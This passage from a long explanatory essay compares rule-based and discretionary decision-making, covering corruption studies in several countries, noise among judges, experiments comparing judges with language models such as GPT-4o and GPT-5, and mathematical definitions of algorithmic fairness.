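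Pollution inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat also knew things that a mechanical procedure did not use. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the regulator doubled inspections at some plants but had to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator inspected half of them less than once a year and the ones it suspected of being dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

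Random inspection, however, is a weak alternative to a good score. It stops inspectors from taking bribes over which plants they inspect, but it ignores all information about which plants are dirty, some of which a good score would use. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's own information was poor, so better monitoring could help.

Algorithms have worked well for selecting cases where the data were better. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports that replacing the least productive tenth of Italian tax audits with cases chosen by a trained algorithm raised the evasion detected by 38%. In Paraguay, customs officers using the existing method found fraud in 18% of the shipments they inspected. An algorithm raised this to 73% with about 70% fewer full inspections. At those rates, 300 inspections would find about 219 frauds, compared with 180 from 1,000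 inspections under the old method. But these figures measure detection, and an inspector who finds a fraud can still offer to overlook it for a bribe.

Some of the best evidence for rules also comes from Senegal. In 2021 the country's tax administration began a property census in Dakar, which had no reliable records of what buildings were worth. For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) had officials value properties by their own judgement in 47 randomly chosen neighbourhoods. In 47 others, an algorithm estimated values from satellite images and from features that officials recorded on site. The researchers then compared both sets of values with certified assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties.

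The algorithm's estimates were 45% closer to the assessors' values than the officials' estimates were. The officials undervalued expensive homes the most, so owners in the top fifth by value faced a tax rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. Under the tax code, the rates would have been 8.6% and 4.4%. With the algorithm, the rate for the top fifth rose to 5.2%.

Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that this pattern, though very suggestive of bribery, arose because the officials didn't know what expensive homes were worth. The officials also undervalued such homes when shown photographs of them in an exercise where they had nothing to gain. In the field, they did so to a similar degree whether or not they had met the owner. This is a reason for caution about Bolivia too, since unequal results can come from ignorance or a chaotic building as well as from bribes.

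Officials also distorted valuations out of kindness. They gave the same photographed property a value 31% lower when they heard that the owner was retired, although retired owners in Dakar had neither cheaper homes nor lower incomes than others. But officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of homes. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing poor owners should let officials value those homes and use the algorithm for the rest.

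Rules do better than officials at valuing homes but not at choosing audits, partly because buildings are hard to conceal and the developers in Dakar had nearly 5,000 professional valuations to work from. Tax evasion leaves no comparable record, because the firms that are best at it never appear in the data as evaders.

### Watching officials instead of replacing them

A government can also leave officials their discretion and monitor how they use it. In Bangladesh, anyone who buys or inherits land must apply to a local land office to update the record. The official fee is about $14, but applicants estimated that people like them paid around $80 in bribes. Mattsson (2025), in *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption*, ran an experiment with 311 land offices. For 16 months, officials in some of these offices, along with their supervisors, received monthly scorecards showing how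 many applications each office had finished within the 45-working-day limit and how many were overdue.

The share of applications finished on time rose by six percentage points, or 11%, but bribes didn't fall. The best estimate was that they rose by 15%, and the data were hard to reconcile with a fall of more than 4%. The increase in bribes came from offices that were already faster than most. Mattsson suggests that officials limit their bribe-taking to protect their reputations, and that good scorecards improved these officials' reputations enough for them to take more.

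The experiment doesn't test what happens when discretion is removed, because officials could still approve, refuse or delay any application. It does show a weakness in Klitgaard's formula. Bribery did not fall even though accountability rose, because officials became more accountable only for speed, not for taking bribes. Applicants valued the fastest realistic service at about $26, far less than the usual bribe, so they must have been paying mainly for approval.

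Monitoring has worked better when it measures something that corruption directly affects. Gans-Morse and colleagues report that during a crackdown on public hospitals in Buenos Aires, auditors examined what the hospitals paid for basic supplies, and prices fell by about 15%. Prices rose again as the audits eased, but stayed well below their original level. In Indonesia, missing spending on road projects was about eight percentage points lower in villages that knew the government would audit their projects. In both places, officials kept their discretion over what to buy and from whom.

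Public procurement leaves room for favouritism because officials decide what to buy, who may bid and which bid is best. Putting tenders online takes away some of their chances to exclude outsiders. As India and Indonesia gradually moved tenders online, the quality of what the government bought improved and firms from other regions won more of the contracts. Prices didn't fall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from less corruption or more competition. A separate case study in Indonesia found networks of officials and contractors that had learned to evade the online system's safeguards.

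### Where corruption goes next

A fixed rule gives people a reason to corrupt whatever the rule depends on, starting with the data. If the loan agency's software refuses anyone under 24 months, the officer who enters the number of months now has the power of the officer who used to decide. In Dakar, officials recording the features of buildings made enough mistakes, apparently unintentional, to distort the results. A second algorithm ignored their entries and used only location and built area. It came 56% closer to the assessors' values than the officials did, compared with 45% for the version that used the entries. The second algorithm had done worse in tests before the census began.

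Madagascar's customs service shows that people can deliberately get around a rule meant to limit discretion. The country collects 48% of its tax revenue at the border, according to VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs*. Its rules require import declarations to be assigned to inspectors at random, which should make collusion difficult because an importer's agent can't know whom to bribe. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested whether assignments at the main port were random. With 20 inspectors, for example, each should handle about 5% of an agent's declarations, so a 40% share for one inspector would suggest that the assignments were not random.

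They found many such pairings. The declarations that had bypassed the lottery carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The World Bank explains that accomplices in the customs IT department had been steering declarations to chosen inspectors, and that tax revenue at the port would have been 3% higher without the scheme. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the scheme sent them the most valuable cargoes, so they might well have been rated highly on a scorecard like Bangladesh's.

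When a third party took over the assignments, people found a new way to manipulate them. But the case supports the argument that a published rule is easier to audit than an official's judgement. Chalendard and colleagues could detect the scheme only because customs had announced a precise rule and kept records of what happened.

The people who write a rule can take bribes too. If a clerk changes the months of employment on one file, only the applicant who paid for it benefits. If an analyst lowers the cutoff from 24 months to 18, everyone between the two cutoffs benefits, and no single applicant would pay much for the change. But a company that sells training courses might pay a great deal to have its courses count as employment. Bribes for changing rules would therefore probably be fewer and larger, and come from buyers who profit from the rule repeatedly. Similarly, a hospital official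 can favor one firm by writing a tender that only its scanner can satisfy, even if a computer scores the bids.

Agencies also procure the software, often through large contracts that few of their staff may be competent to judge. The International Growth Centre warns tax authorities about insiders who misuse data and about dependence on a single supplier. Once only one company can alter a benefits system, that company has the kind of monopoly that contributes to corruption in Klitgaard's formula.

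Corruption in writing the rules or awarding contracts for the system is much harder to measure than bribery at a counter. Researchers in La Paz could ask hundreds of people whether an officer had wanted money, but a single bribe to win a contract leaves no pattern across thousands of files. A country could therefore record a fall in petty bribery while losing more than before to corruption higher up.

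### The tasks the argument fits

Automation is most likely to reduce corruption where officials control access to something people are already entitled to, such as identity cards and benefit payments. These decisions depend on a few recorded facts, and an official's judgment adds little. The software also has to cover every step at which someone could delay or approve a case, including delivery. In Senegal, software chose which firms to audit but inspectors still did the audits, so a corrupt inspector would have had almost as much opportunity to take bribes as before.

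The case for removing discretion is much weaker when the work is to find what people are hiding. A government that stops tax or pollution inspectors from choosing their targets loses the use of their knowledge, and may not reduce bribery. It can expect to do better by checking results, as the auditors in Buenos Aires did with prices, or by giving inspectors a score that they can override if they record their reasons.

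The loan scheme falls in between. Software is well suited to counting months of employment if the figures come straight from payroll records, but not to deciding whether the recovered patient's missing year should count. Any exception for illness also creates a new opportunity for bribery, because an applicant can pay a doctor to sign a false certificate or a clerk to accept one. The British government had a similar worry about unverified claims when it defended its pandemic grants.

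Making exceptions for individual circumstances does create opportunities for corruption, but how many depends on the evidence the exception requires. If a hospital sends treatment dates directly to the agency, no loan officer handles them, and the exception is nearly as hard to corrupt as the rule. If an applicant worked for cash and her employer kept no records, the software has nothing to check. Either an official must decide whether to believe her, or the agency must refuse her along with everyone else who can't prove the months they worked.

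## How consistently human judges and AI models decide

When an agency lets officials decide whether to believe an applicant who worked for cash, two honest officials may disagree. Defenders of discretion assume that officials use it to respond to relevant differences between cases. If officials mostly follow their own habits, the applicant is neither judged by a uniform rule nor treated according to her circumstances.

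### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. Bias is an error that deciders share. As a review on Econlib explains, a lender that turns down too many applicants is biased, but one that approves the right proportion can still approve the wrong people.

For decisions that are numbers, such as prison terms, statisticians combine the two:

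average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose the right sentence for a crime is six years. If half the judges give four years and half give eight, the bias is zero, the noise is two years and the average squared error is 4. If every judge gives eight years, the bias is two years, the noise is zero and the average squared error is again 4. By this measure, the two courts are equally bad. Someone who cares about equal treatment will think the first court has an extra fault, because it gives some offenders twice the sentence of others for the same crime.

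Noise takes three forms. Level noise is a difference in how severe judges are on average. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges rank cases. If Judge A gives a burglar four years and a fraudster eight, and Judge B does the reverse, both average six years, so comparing their averages would not reveal the difference. Occasion noise is variation within one person, who may decide the same case differently when tired or rushed. Sibony and Sunstein, summarising the book, say that pattern noise is often the largest of the three.

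They cite a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. In a 1977 study, 47 judges considered the same burglary and recommended anything from 30 days to five years. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2026) objects that such studies have used short imaginary cases, with nothing at stake, and small, mixed groups of judges. Judges who read two paragraphs about a burglary have to imagine the rest, and some of the variation may come from differences in what they imagine.

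### Bail hearings in Houston

Records of real decisions avoid that problem. Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, is a useful example because it replaced a rule with a standard. Until 2019 a written schedule set bail for minor offences, starting at $500 and rising in $500 steps with the charge and the defendant's record. Magistrates nearly always followed it, in hearings lasting a minute or two, and most defendants couldn't pay.

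After a lawsuit, the county agreed to release most people accused of minor offences without holding a hearing. In six kinds of case, including domestic violence and new offences by people already on bail, a magistrate now hears both sides and either grants a personal bond, which frees the defendant on a promise to return to court, or demands money. Demanding money requires "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee.

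Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 of these decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and early 2025 in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* The magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of the cases. The researchers first tested whether a small decision tree could reproduce each magistrate's rulings. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over 24 and whether the defendant has earlier warrants. Each tree used at most five questions for any one defendant.

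For each magistrate, the researchers generated every tree that performed nearly as well as the best one. If all of those trees got a ruling wrong, the researchers called the case "unexplainable" and set it aside. These cases made up 18% of the total, ranging from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates. The researchers then fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the rulings.

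That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, since the researchers had already removed the cases that trees handled worst. Before the removal, the best tree matched between about 60% and 99% of a magistrate's rulings. But the trees' accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers gave the two outcomes equal weight, so the trees weren't succeeding just by predicting that magistrates would nearly always demand money.

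The researchers read the court forms for 100 of the unexplainable cases and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with the boxes for both kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew something from outside the county, for example that a defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere. The rest depended on details that the database had no field for. For example, two men faced the same category of family assault charge. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the magistrate required a money bond.

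Defenders of discretion can fairly say they had cases like these in mind, since the magistrates noticed relevant facts that a formula working from the database would have missed. Defenders of rules can answer that a clerical error is no argument for discretion, and that the county could record injuries and out-of-county charges and add them to a formula. The study doesn't include a count of how many of the 100 cases were of each kind, so we can't tell from it how often individual attention made the difference. The forms also show only what each magistrate wrote down, and another magistrate might have given the same detail less weight.

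### The same defendant before another magistrate

Manchanda and colleagues then matched cases that looked alike on paper, giving most weight to features such as the offence and the defendant's age. Two similar cases before the same magistrate ended the same way 76% of the time. When the magistrates were different, the figure was about 55%, which the researchers call close to random guessing.

That comparison is valid only if the two outcomes are equally common, and they aren't. Two magistrates who each demanded money from a random 82.5% of defendants would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Agreement as low as 55% suggests that some magistrates release people much more often than others (level noise), or that the matched cases were not typical of all the cases. By the same arithmetic, 76% is only a little better than chance for a magistrate with the average release rate.

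The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because important differences between cases that the database doesn't record should reduce a magistrate's agreement with himself as well as with his colleagues. Such differences would explain the gap only if magistrates heard different kinds of case. To some extent they did, since a program predicting the magistrate from the case file was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. The gap therefore probably overstates the noise somewhat.

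The magistrates' decisions also showed pattern noise. When the researchers applied their models of two magistrates to the same cases, the models gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. Age mattered to all 21 magistrates. Race was among the 15 most important factors for 12 of them, though that doesn't show whether it helped or hurt defendants, or whether it was a proxy for another factor. A magistrate who always treated Black defendants worse would still score very well on self-consistency.

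Each of the 21 magistrates therefore seems to have decided largely by a rule, but the rules differed and nobody had published them, so defendants faced rigid decisions they could not predict.

### A war-crimes appeal

Experiments can show what a magistrate would have done had one fact been different, which court records can't, because researchers change that fact and keep everything else the same. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a commander of aiding an army that attacked civilians. The legal question was whether he could be guilty without having directed his help specifically at the crimes.

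The researchers varied the precedent and the description of the defendant. Judges read either an earlier decision that this "specific direction" was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, or one that it was essential. The defendant was described either as deeply regretting the violence and later helping to lead a reconciliation commission, or as showing no remorse and ridiculing the tribunal.

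Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, whereas the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but didn't mention the defendant's character. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann 2021) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent.

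Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The model followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no detectable difference. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was remorseful. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs of that version, while 40% of the judges did. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons supporting one result and then chose the other, which the model never did.

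The judges had only about an hour, and 31 is a small number to divide among four versions. The precedent was also persuasive, not binding, so a judge who rejected it broke no law. It is harder to defend letting remorse after a war decide whether someone was guilty during it. (Posner and Saran allow that a judge might treat remorse as a clue to what the defendant had intended.)

### A car accident and a cap on damages

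*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2024) reports a second experiment, in which 61 federal judges considered a more ordinary dispute. A crash severely injured a woman while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would get all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

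Some judges had to imagine they sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the place of the accident. The others had to imagine they sat in South Dakota, where courts follow a standard and use the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time, because earlier South Dakota decisions suggested it. The crash always happened in one of the two states while both friends lived in the other. The researchers also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

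Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, 25 times for each of the eight versions. The table combines the versions that differ only in who was sympathetic.

| Court and facts | What the law required | Judges who complied | GPT-5 runs that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule, crash in Nebraska | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming rule, crash in Kansas | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
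| South Dakota standard, home in Nebraska | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota standard, home in Kansas | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic friend, whereas the judges had responded to character in the war-crimes case.

The judges complied more often under the rule (10 of 13) than under the standard (22 of 48), as defenders of rules would expect. But the rule favoured the law of the state where the crash happened, while the standard favoured the law of the friends' home state. A judge who simply thought that the place of the crash should settle the matter would always comply under Wyoming's rule and never under South Dakota's standard, whether or not rules constrain judges better. Spamann and Klerman did find that judges under the standard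 tended to decide by the place of the crash. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need a court with a firm rule in favour of the friends' home state. With only 13 judges under the rule, the difference could also be partly chance. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann reported "stronger evidence" that rules constrain more than standards, but they later called the evidence weak at best.

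The cap made a clearer difference. The law required it in 28 of the 61 cases (46%), and the judges applied it in 19 (31%). They applied it in nine of the 28 cases where the law required it (32%) and in 10 of the 33 where the law excluded it (30%), so they applied it at about the same rate whether or not the law required it. *Bias in Choice of Law* (Klerman, 2023), a study of real vehicle accident cases, also found some evidence that American courts tend to favour plaintiffs when they choose which state's law to apply.

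### Did the judges err or do justice?

Some of the judges plainly made mistakes. In the story, the driver moved to another state after the crash, but only where the friends lived when it happened counts. According to Posner and Saran's reading of the opinions, 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer relied on the later move.

Posner and Saran suggest that other judges saw what the law required and thought it unjust. The materials described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail, and a cap leaves the worst injured with the largest uncompensated loss. Courts in 14 American states have struck down caps of this kind. Both Wyoming judges who refused to apply the cap relied on a public policy exception. Legal realists, who think judges have always decided partly on moral and practical grounds, would see this as part of a judge's job.

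A third possibility is that many of the "errors" were lawful. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, because it requires judges to consider where the injury happened as well as where the parties lived. One judge chose Kansas because the crash, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. If the standard allowed either answer, 58 of the 61 judges followed the law, and only the three Wyoming judges who departed from the rule broke it.

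Even on that generous reading, two women with identical injuries could be awarded $250,000 or $750,000 depending on the judge. That difference is noise even if there is no right answer. If judges refused the cap because it was unjust, only the women whose judges applied it suffered that injustice. Refusing the cap wasn't equity in Aristotle's sense either, because the legislature can't have overlooked severe injuries when they are the only ones a $250,000 cap affects. When the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, it removed the cap for every plaintiff and gave a reason that people could dispute.

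The war-crimes judges gave no such reason. If they believed remorse was relevant to guilt, they could have written that, and the prosecution could have replied. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner doubts a model's written reasons are its real ones. But Spamann and Klöhn's results raise the same doubt about human judges.

Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o judged worse than the professionals did. When Spamann and Klöhn ran the war-crimes experiment with 91 law students, the students behaved much like the model. Posner and Saran conclude that the model must be the worse judge, unless students judge better than judges do. But students could be better at applying a precedent to a clear question and worse at the rest of the work. Experience can teach judges when a rule will do harm, but also that nobody checks their decisions.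 The experiment can't distinguish these effects because it had no independent measure of a just result.

### Other models and other wordings

Posner and Saran accept that running a model repeatedly is more like asking one person the same question many times than asking many judges. The 200 runs of GPT-5 therefore measure the equivalent of occasion noise, and GPT-5 showed none in its verdicts. If every court used one model with the same instructions, level and pattern noise between judges would disappear because the same model would decide every case, but a mistake in the model would affect every court.

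Different models disagree with each other. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score in the car-accident case, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where the friends had lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. An audit that checked only for consistency would have missed these errors.

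The models differed similarly in the war-crimes case. Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, but Llama 4 Scout responded to both. GPT-4.1 at one setting tended to decide contrary to the precedent. Newer models than these are now available, and the stronger models in this group followed the law more closely. Still, a court that replaced its judges with software would have to choose a model, and defendants' results could depend on that choice as they now depend on the judge.

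Sibony and Sunstein call algorithms "noise-free" because the same input should always give the same output. That is true of a checklist or a credit score, but language models usually generate words partly at random. Posner and Saran cite 2025 work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on hypothetical legal disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to exactly the same question in up to half of the disputes, even with the randomness setting at zero.

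Rewording a request adds another source of variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how consistent 25 models that grade other texts were when a request was repeated and when it was reworded. Rewording reduced consistency on all four tasks, but by enough to matter in practice on only two. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test with ten questions, found that an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict on several and made verdicts on already close questions less stable. Neither test involved court cases, but people tend to go to court over close questions.

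GPT-4o's behaviour in the war-crimes case also depended on how Posner and Saran framed the task. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, the defendant's character still didn't affect its decisions, but it stopped following the precedent. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge, the defendant's character began to affect its answers. GPT-5 was steadier in the car-accident case, where it again followed the law every time after Posner and Saran rewrote its instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment.

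Some American judges already consult models about what words mean. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that such a question assumes there is one correct answer. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein re-examined published examples of this practice and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could reverse the answer. They add that even a stable answer would still have to measure the right thing. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' readings of legal terms with those of ordinary people and found at best a moderate correlation.

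Consistent answers can also be badly reasoned. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board averaged 72% for factual correctness but under 40% for legal reasoning. One examiner remarked that a written ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Current models may well perform better.

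A court could give its model the same instructions in every case and test in advance whether rewording them changes the results, but it has much less control over how the parties present their arguments. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, found that models were highly sensitive to counterarguments as well as prompts. In the car-accident experiment, GPT-5 read identical briefs in all 25 runs of each version, so its perfect score doesn't show whether the driver could have won by hiring a better lawyer. Human judges respond to good advocacy too. To compare judges and models fairly, researchers would have to give both the same dispute several times, with stronger and weaker lawyers on each side.

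## What mathematical definitions of fairness settle

Comparing judges and models on the same dispute requires a definition of when two disputes are the same. A programmer has to make that definition precise, because a program can only apply "treat like cases alike" as a calculation. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed a calculation that computer scientists still debate.

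### Individual fairness

Let d(x, y) measure how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 if they are alike in every way that matters to 1 if they are completely different. Let D(x, y) measure how differently the system treats them. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the gap between their chances of a yes. The system satisfies individual fairness if, for every pair of applicants,

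D(x, y) ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%.

The definition refers to chances because Dwork and colleagues let a system decide partly at random. Hardly any useful system would pass otherwise. Under the 24-month rule, an applicant with 24 months' employment is certain to get the loan and one with 23 months is certain not to. D is therefore 1, and the rule fails unless a one-month difference makes two people completely different. The agency could pass by raising the chance of approval gradually, say from zero at 12 months to 100% at 36 months, or about four percentage points a month. But approval would then depend partly on chance, and an applicant with 23 months could no longer tell from the published terms whether she would get the loan. So a definition meant to express equal treatment counts against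 the sharp, predictable rules that Hayek and Scalia admired.

Everything else depends on d, and Dwork and colleagues don't say what should go into it. They wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They admit that justifying a measure is one of the hardest parts of their approach. If d counts only months in the current job, the distance between the recovered patient and the man who drifts from job to job is zero, and the agency must treat them identically. If d counts whole careers, the patient is close to applicants with long, steady employment. The formula works with either measure and gives no reason to prefer one. Westen's complaint about equality applies here too, since the moral judgment is all in deciding who is alike.

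If a lender had to publish d, its measure of how similar two applicants are, it would at least have to state which circumstances it counts. Applicants could then dispute that list without understanding the model. Binns describes attempts to avoid choosing the circumstances by learning d from past data or from a panel's judgments about pairs of people. But past data reflect past views about who is comparable, and somebody has to choose the panel.

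Individual fairness also captures only half of Aristotle's principle. It limits how differently a system may treat similar people, but doesn't require the system to treat different people differently. A system that refuses everyone satisfies the definition, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out, though it is plainly unfair. The definition would not have helped Thlimmenos, who complained that Greece treated him like offenders he did not resemble. Requiring a minimum difference in treatment wouldn't help much, because two very different applicants may both deserve a loan.

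### Counting errors by group

Other definitions compare groups. Statistical parity, the simplest, requires a system to approve the same proportion of each group. Dwork and colleagues thought it inadequate. A lender could satisfy it by approving the best-qualified men and picking women at random until the proportions matched.

Most of the alternatives count mistakes. Suppose a learned score flags some offenders as likely to reoffend. Researchers then use these terms:

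- Base rate (p): the share of a group who reoffend.
- Calibration: people with the same score reoffend equally often, whichever group they belong to.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of people who don't reoffend whom the score flags anyway.
- False negative rate (FNR): the share of reoffenders whom the score misses.

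PPV and the false positive rate both depend on the number of people wrongly flagged, but they divide by different totals. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed what follows. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score catches pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

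FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This is true, for example, of two groups of 100 people with different base rates that both have a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
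| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A flagged person in either group has a 60% chance of reoffending, but people who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The score in the example isn't fully calibrated, and making it mean the same thing in both groups widens the gap in false positive rates. Among people it doesn't flag, 20 of 50 reoffend in group A but only 8 of 80 in group B. Suppose instead that "high risk" means a 60% chance of reoffending and "low risk" a 10% chance in both groups. With 50 reoffenders in group A, the score must then rate 80 of its members high risk, and 32 of them won't reoffend. The false positive rate rises to 64% in group A and stays at 10% in group B.

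*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a related proof about the scores themselves. Unless prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates, a calibrated score must have different averages for the two groups' reoffenders, for their non-reoffenders, or for both. Both proofs appeared during the dispute over COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending. Its critics cited error rates, while its makers cited positive predictive value (PPV).

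These results prove that no imperfect score can satisfy every measure of fairness when base rates differ, however skilled or well-meaning its designers are. Courts cannot avoid the problem by returning to human judges, because the same arithmetic identity applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions, including those a magistrate makes by instinct.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The philosopher Robert Long thinks the gap in false positive rates is not unjust in itself. In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), he imagines a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers can't measure height, so they exclude everyone with a long stride. A given stride predicts height equally well for men and women. Because more men are tall, the organisers wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 men who could have gone safely (50%), but only 20 of the 100 women (20%). Yet they treat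 a man and a woman with the same stride the same way.

On Long's view, fairness depends on where the organisers set the cutoff, and whether it gives enough weight to the interests of people they might wrongly exclude. To equalise the error rates, the organisers would have to exclude women whose strides would be acceptable in men. Long adds a case where equal error rates would hurt the group they are supposed to protect. If a government gave money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would mean that Black defendants had to show a higher risk than white defendants to get the money.

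Long's argument is strong if the base rates are right and nobody is to blame for the difference between them. Both are true of height, but crime records show who was arrested or convicted, not who offended. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that the police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, especially for minor drug use. A score fitted to arrests can then be perfectly calibrated and still overstate how often Black defendants offend. Long's argument doesn't justify this error, and Long does not call COMPAS fair.

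Even with accurate records, the people in group A who would not reoffend bear a real burden. Chouldechova shows that if a high score brings a harsher penalty, unequal error rates lead to unequal punishment of people who go on to behave the same way, and says that fairness is an ethical concept, not a statistical one. The British test for indirect discrimination accommodates both positions fairly well. A gap of 40% against 10% would be a disadvantage that needs to be justified, and Long's point about equal treatment of equal risks might be part of the justification.

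### Different cutoffs, more facts, or constraints in training

The most direct way to close the gap is to give each group its own cutoff. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows how to do this with either of two targets. The first is equal rates of both false positives and false negatives, and the second is only an equal chance of success for people who deserve it, such as borrowers who would repay. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) that a court deciding which defendants to detain before trial should use one cutoff for everyone if it wants the best balance between preventing violent crime and avoiding detention. If the court also requires equal false positive rates across races, its best policy uses a different cutoff for each race.

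They give the example of detaining Black defendants whose risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%. If a Black and a white defendant each had a 15% risk, the white defendant would be detained and the Black defendant released because of their race. That breaches formal equality, and on the ordinary legal definition it is direct discrimination against the white defendant. If biased arrest records overstate Black defendants' risk, correcting the estimates would be a better remedy than separate cutoffs, because the court could then apply one cutoff to everyone.

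Separate cutoffs also lose some accuracy. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) reports a test on data about defendants in Florida. Raising the cutoff for Black defendants from 45% to 50%, while keeping it at 45% for everyone else, lowered their false positive rate from 44.8% to 34.3%, compared with 22.0% for other defendants. It also lowered the share of Black defendants who reoffended that the score correctly flagged, from 72.0% to 62.8%.

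A decision-maker can also achieve equality by treating the advantaged group worse. In the worked example, a court could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 24 more of its members, which would help nobody in group A. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) shows that a decision-maker who aims only to narrow the gap may do something similar by accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. Under an alternative the paper calls Rawlsian, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

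Adding facts about each person is less controversial. The gap in false positive rates shrinks as those facts improve predictions, because the middle term of Chouldechova's identity gets smaller. If PPV rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in the worked example and nothing else changed, the false positive rates would fall from 40% and 10% to about 7% and 2%. Group A's rate would still be higher, but by about five percentage points instead of 30.

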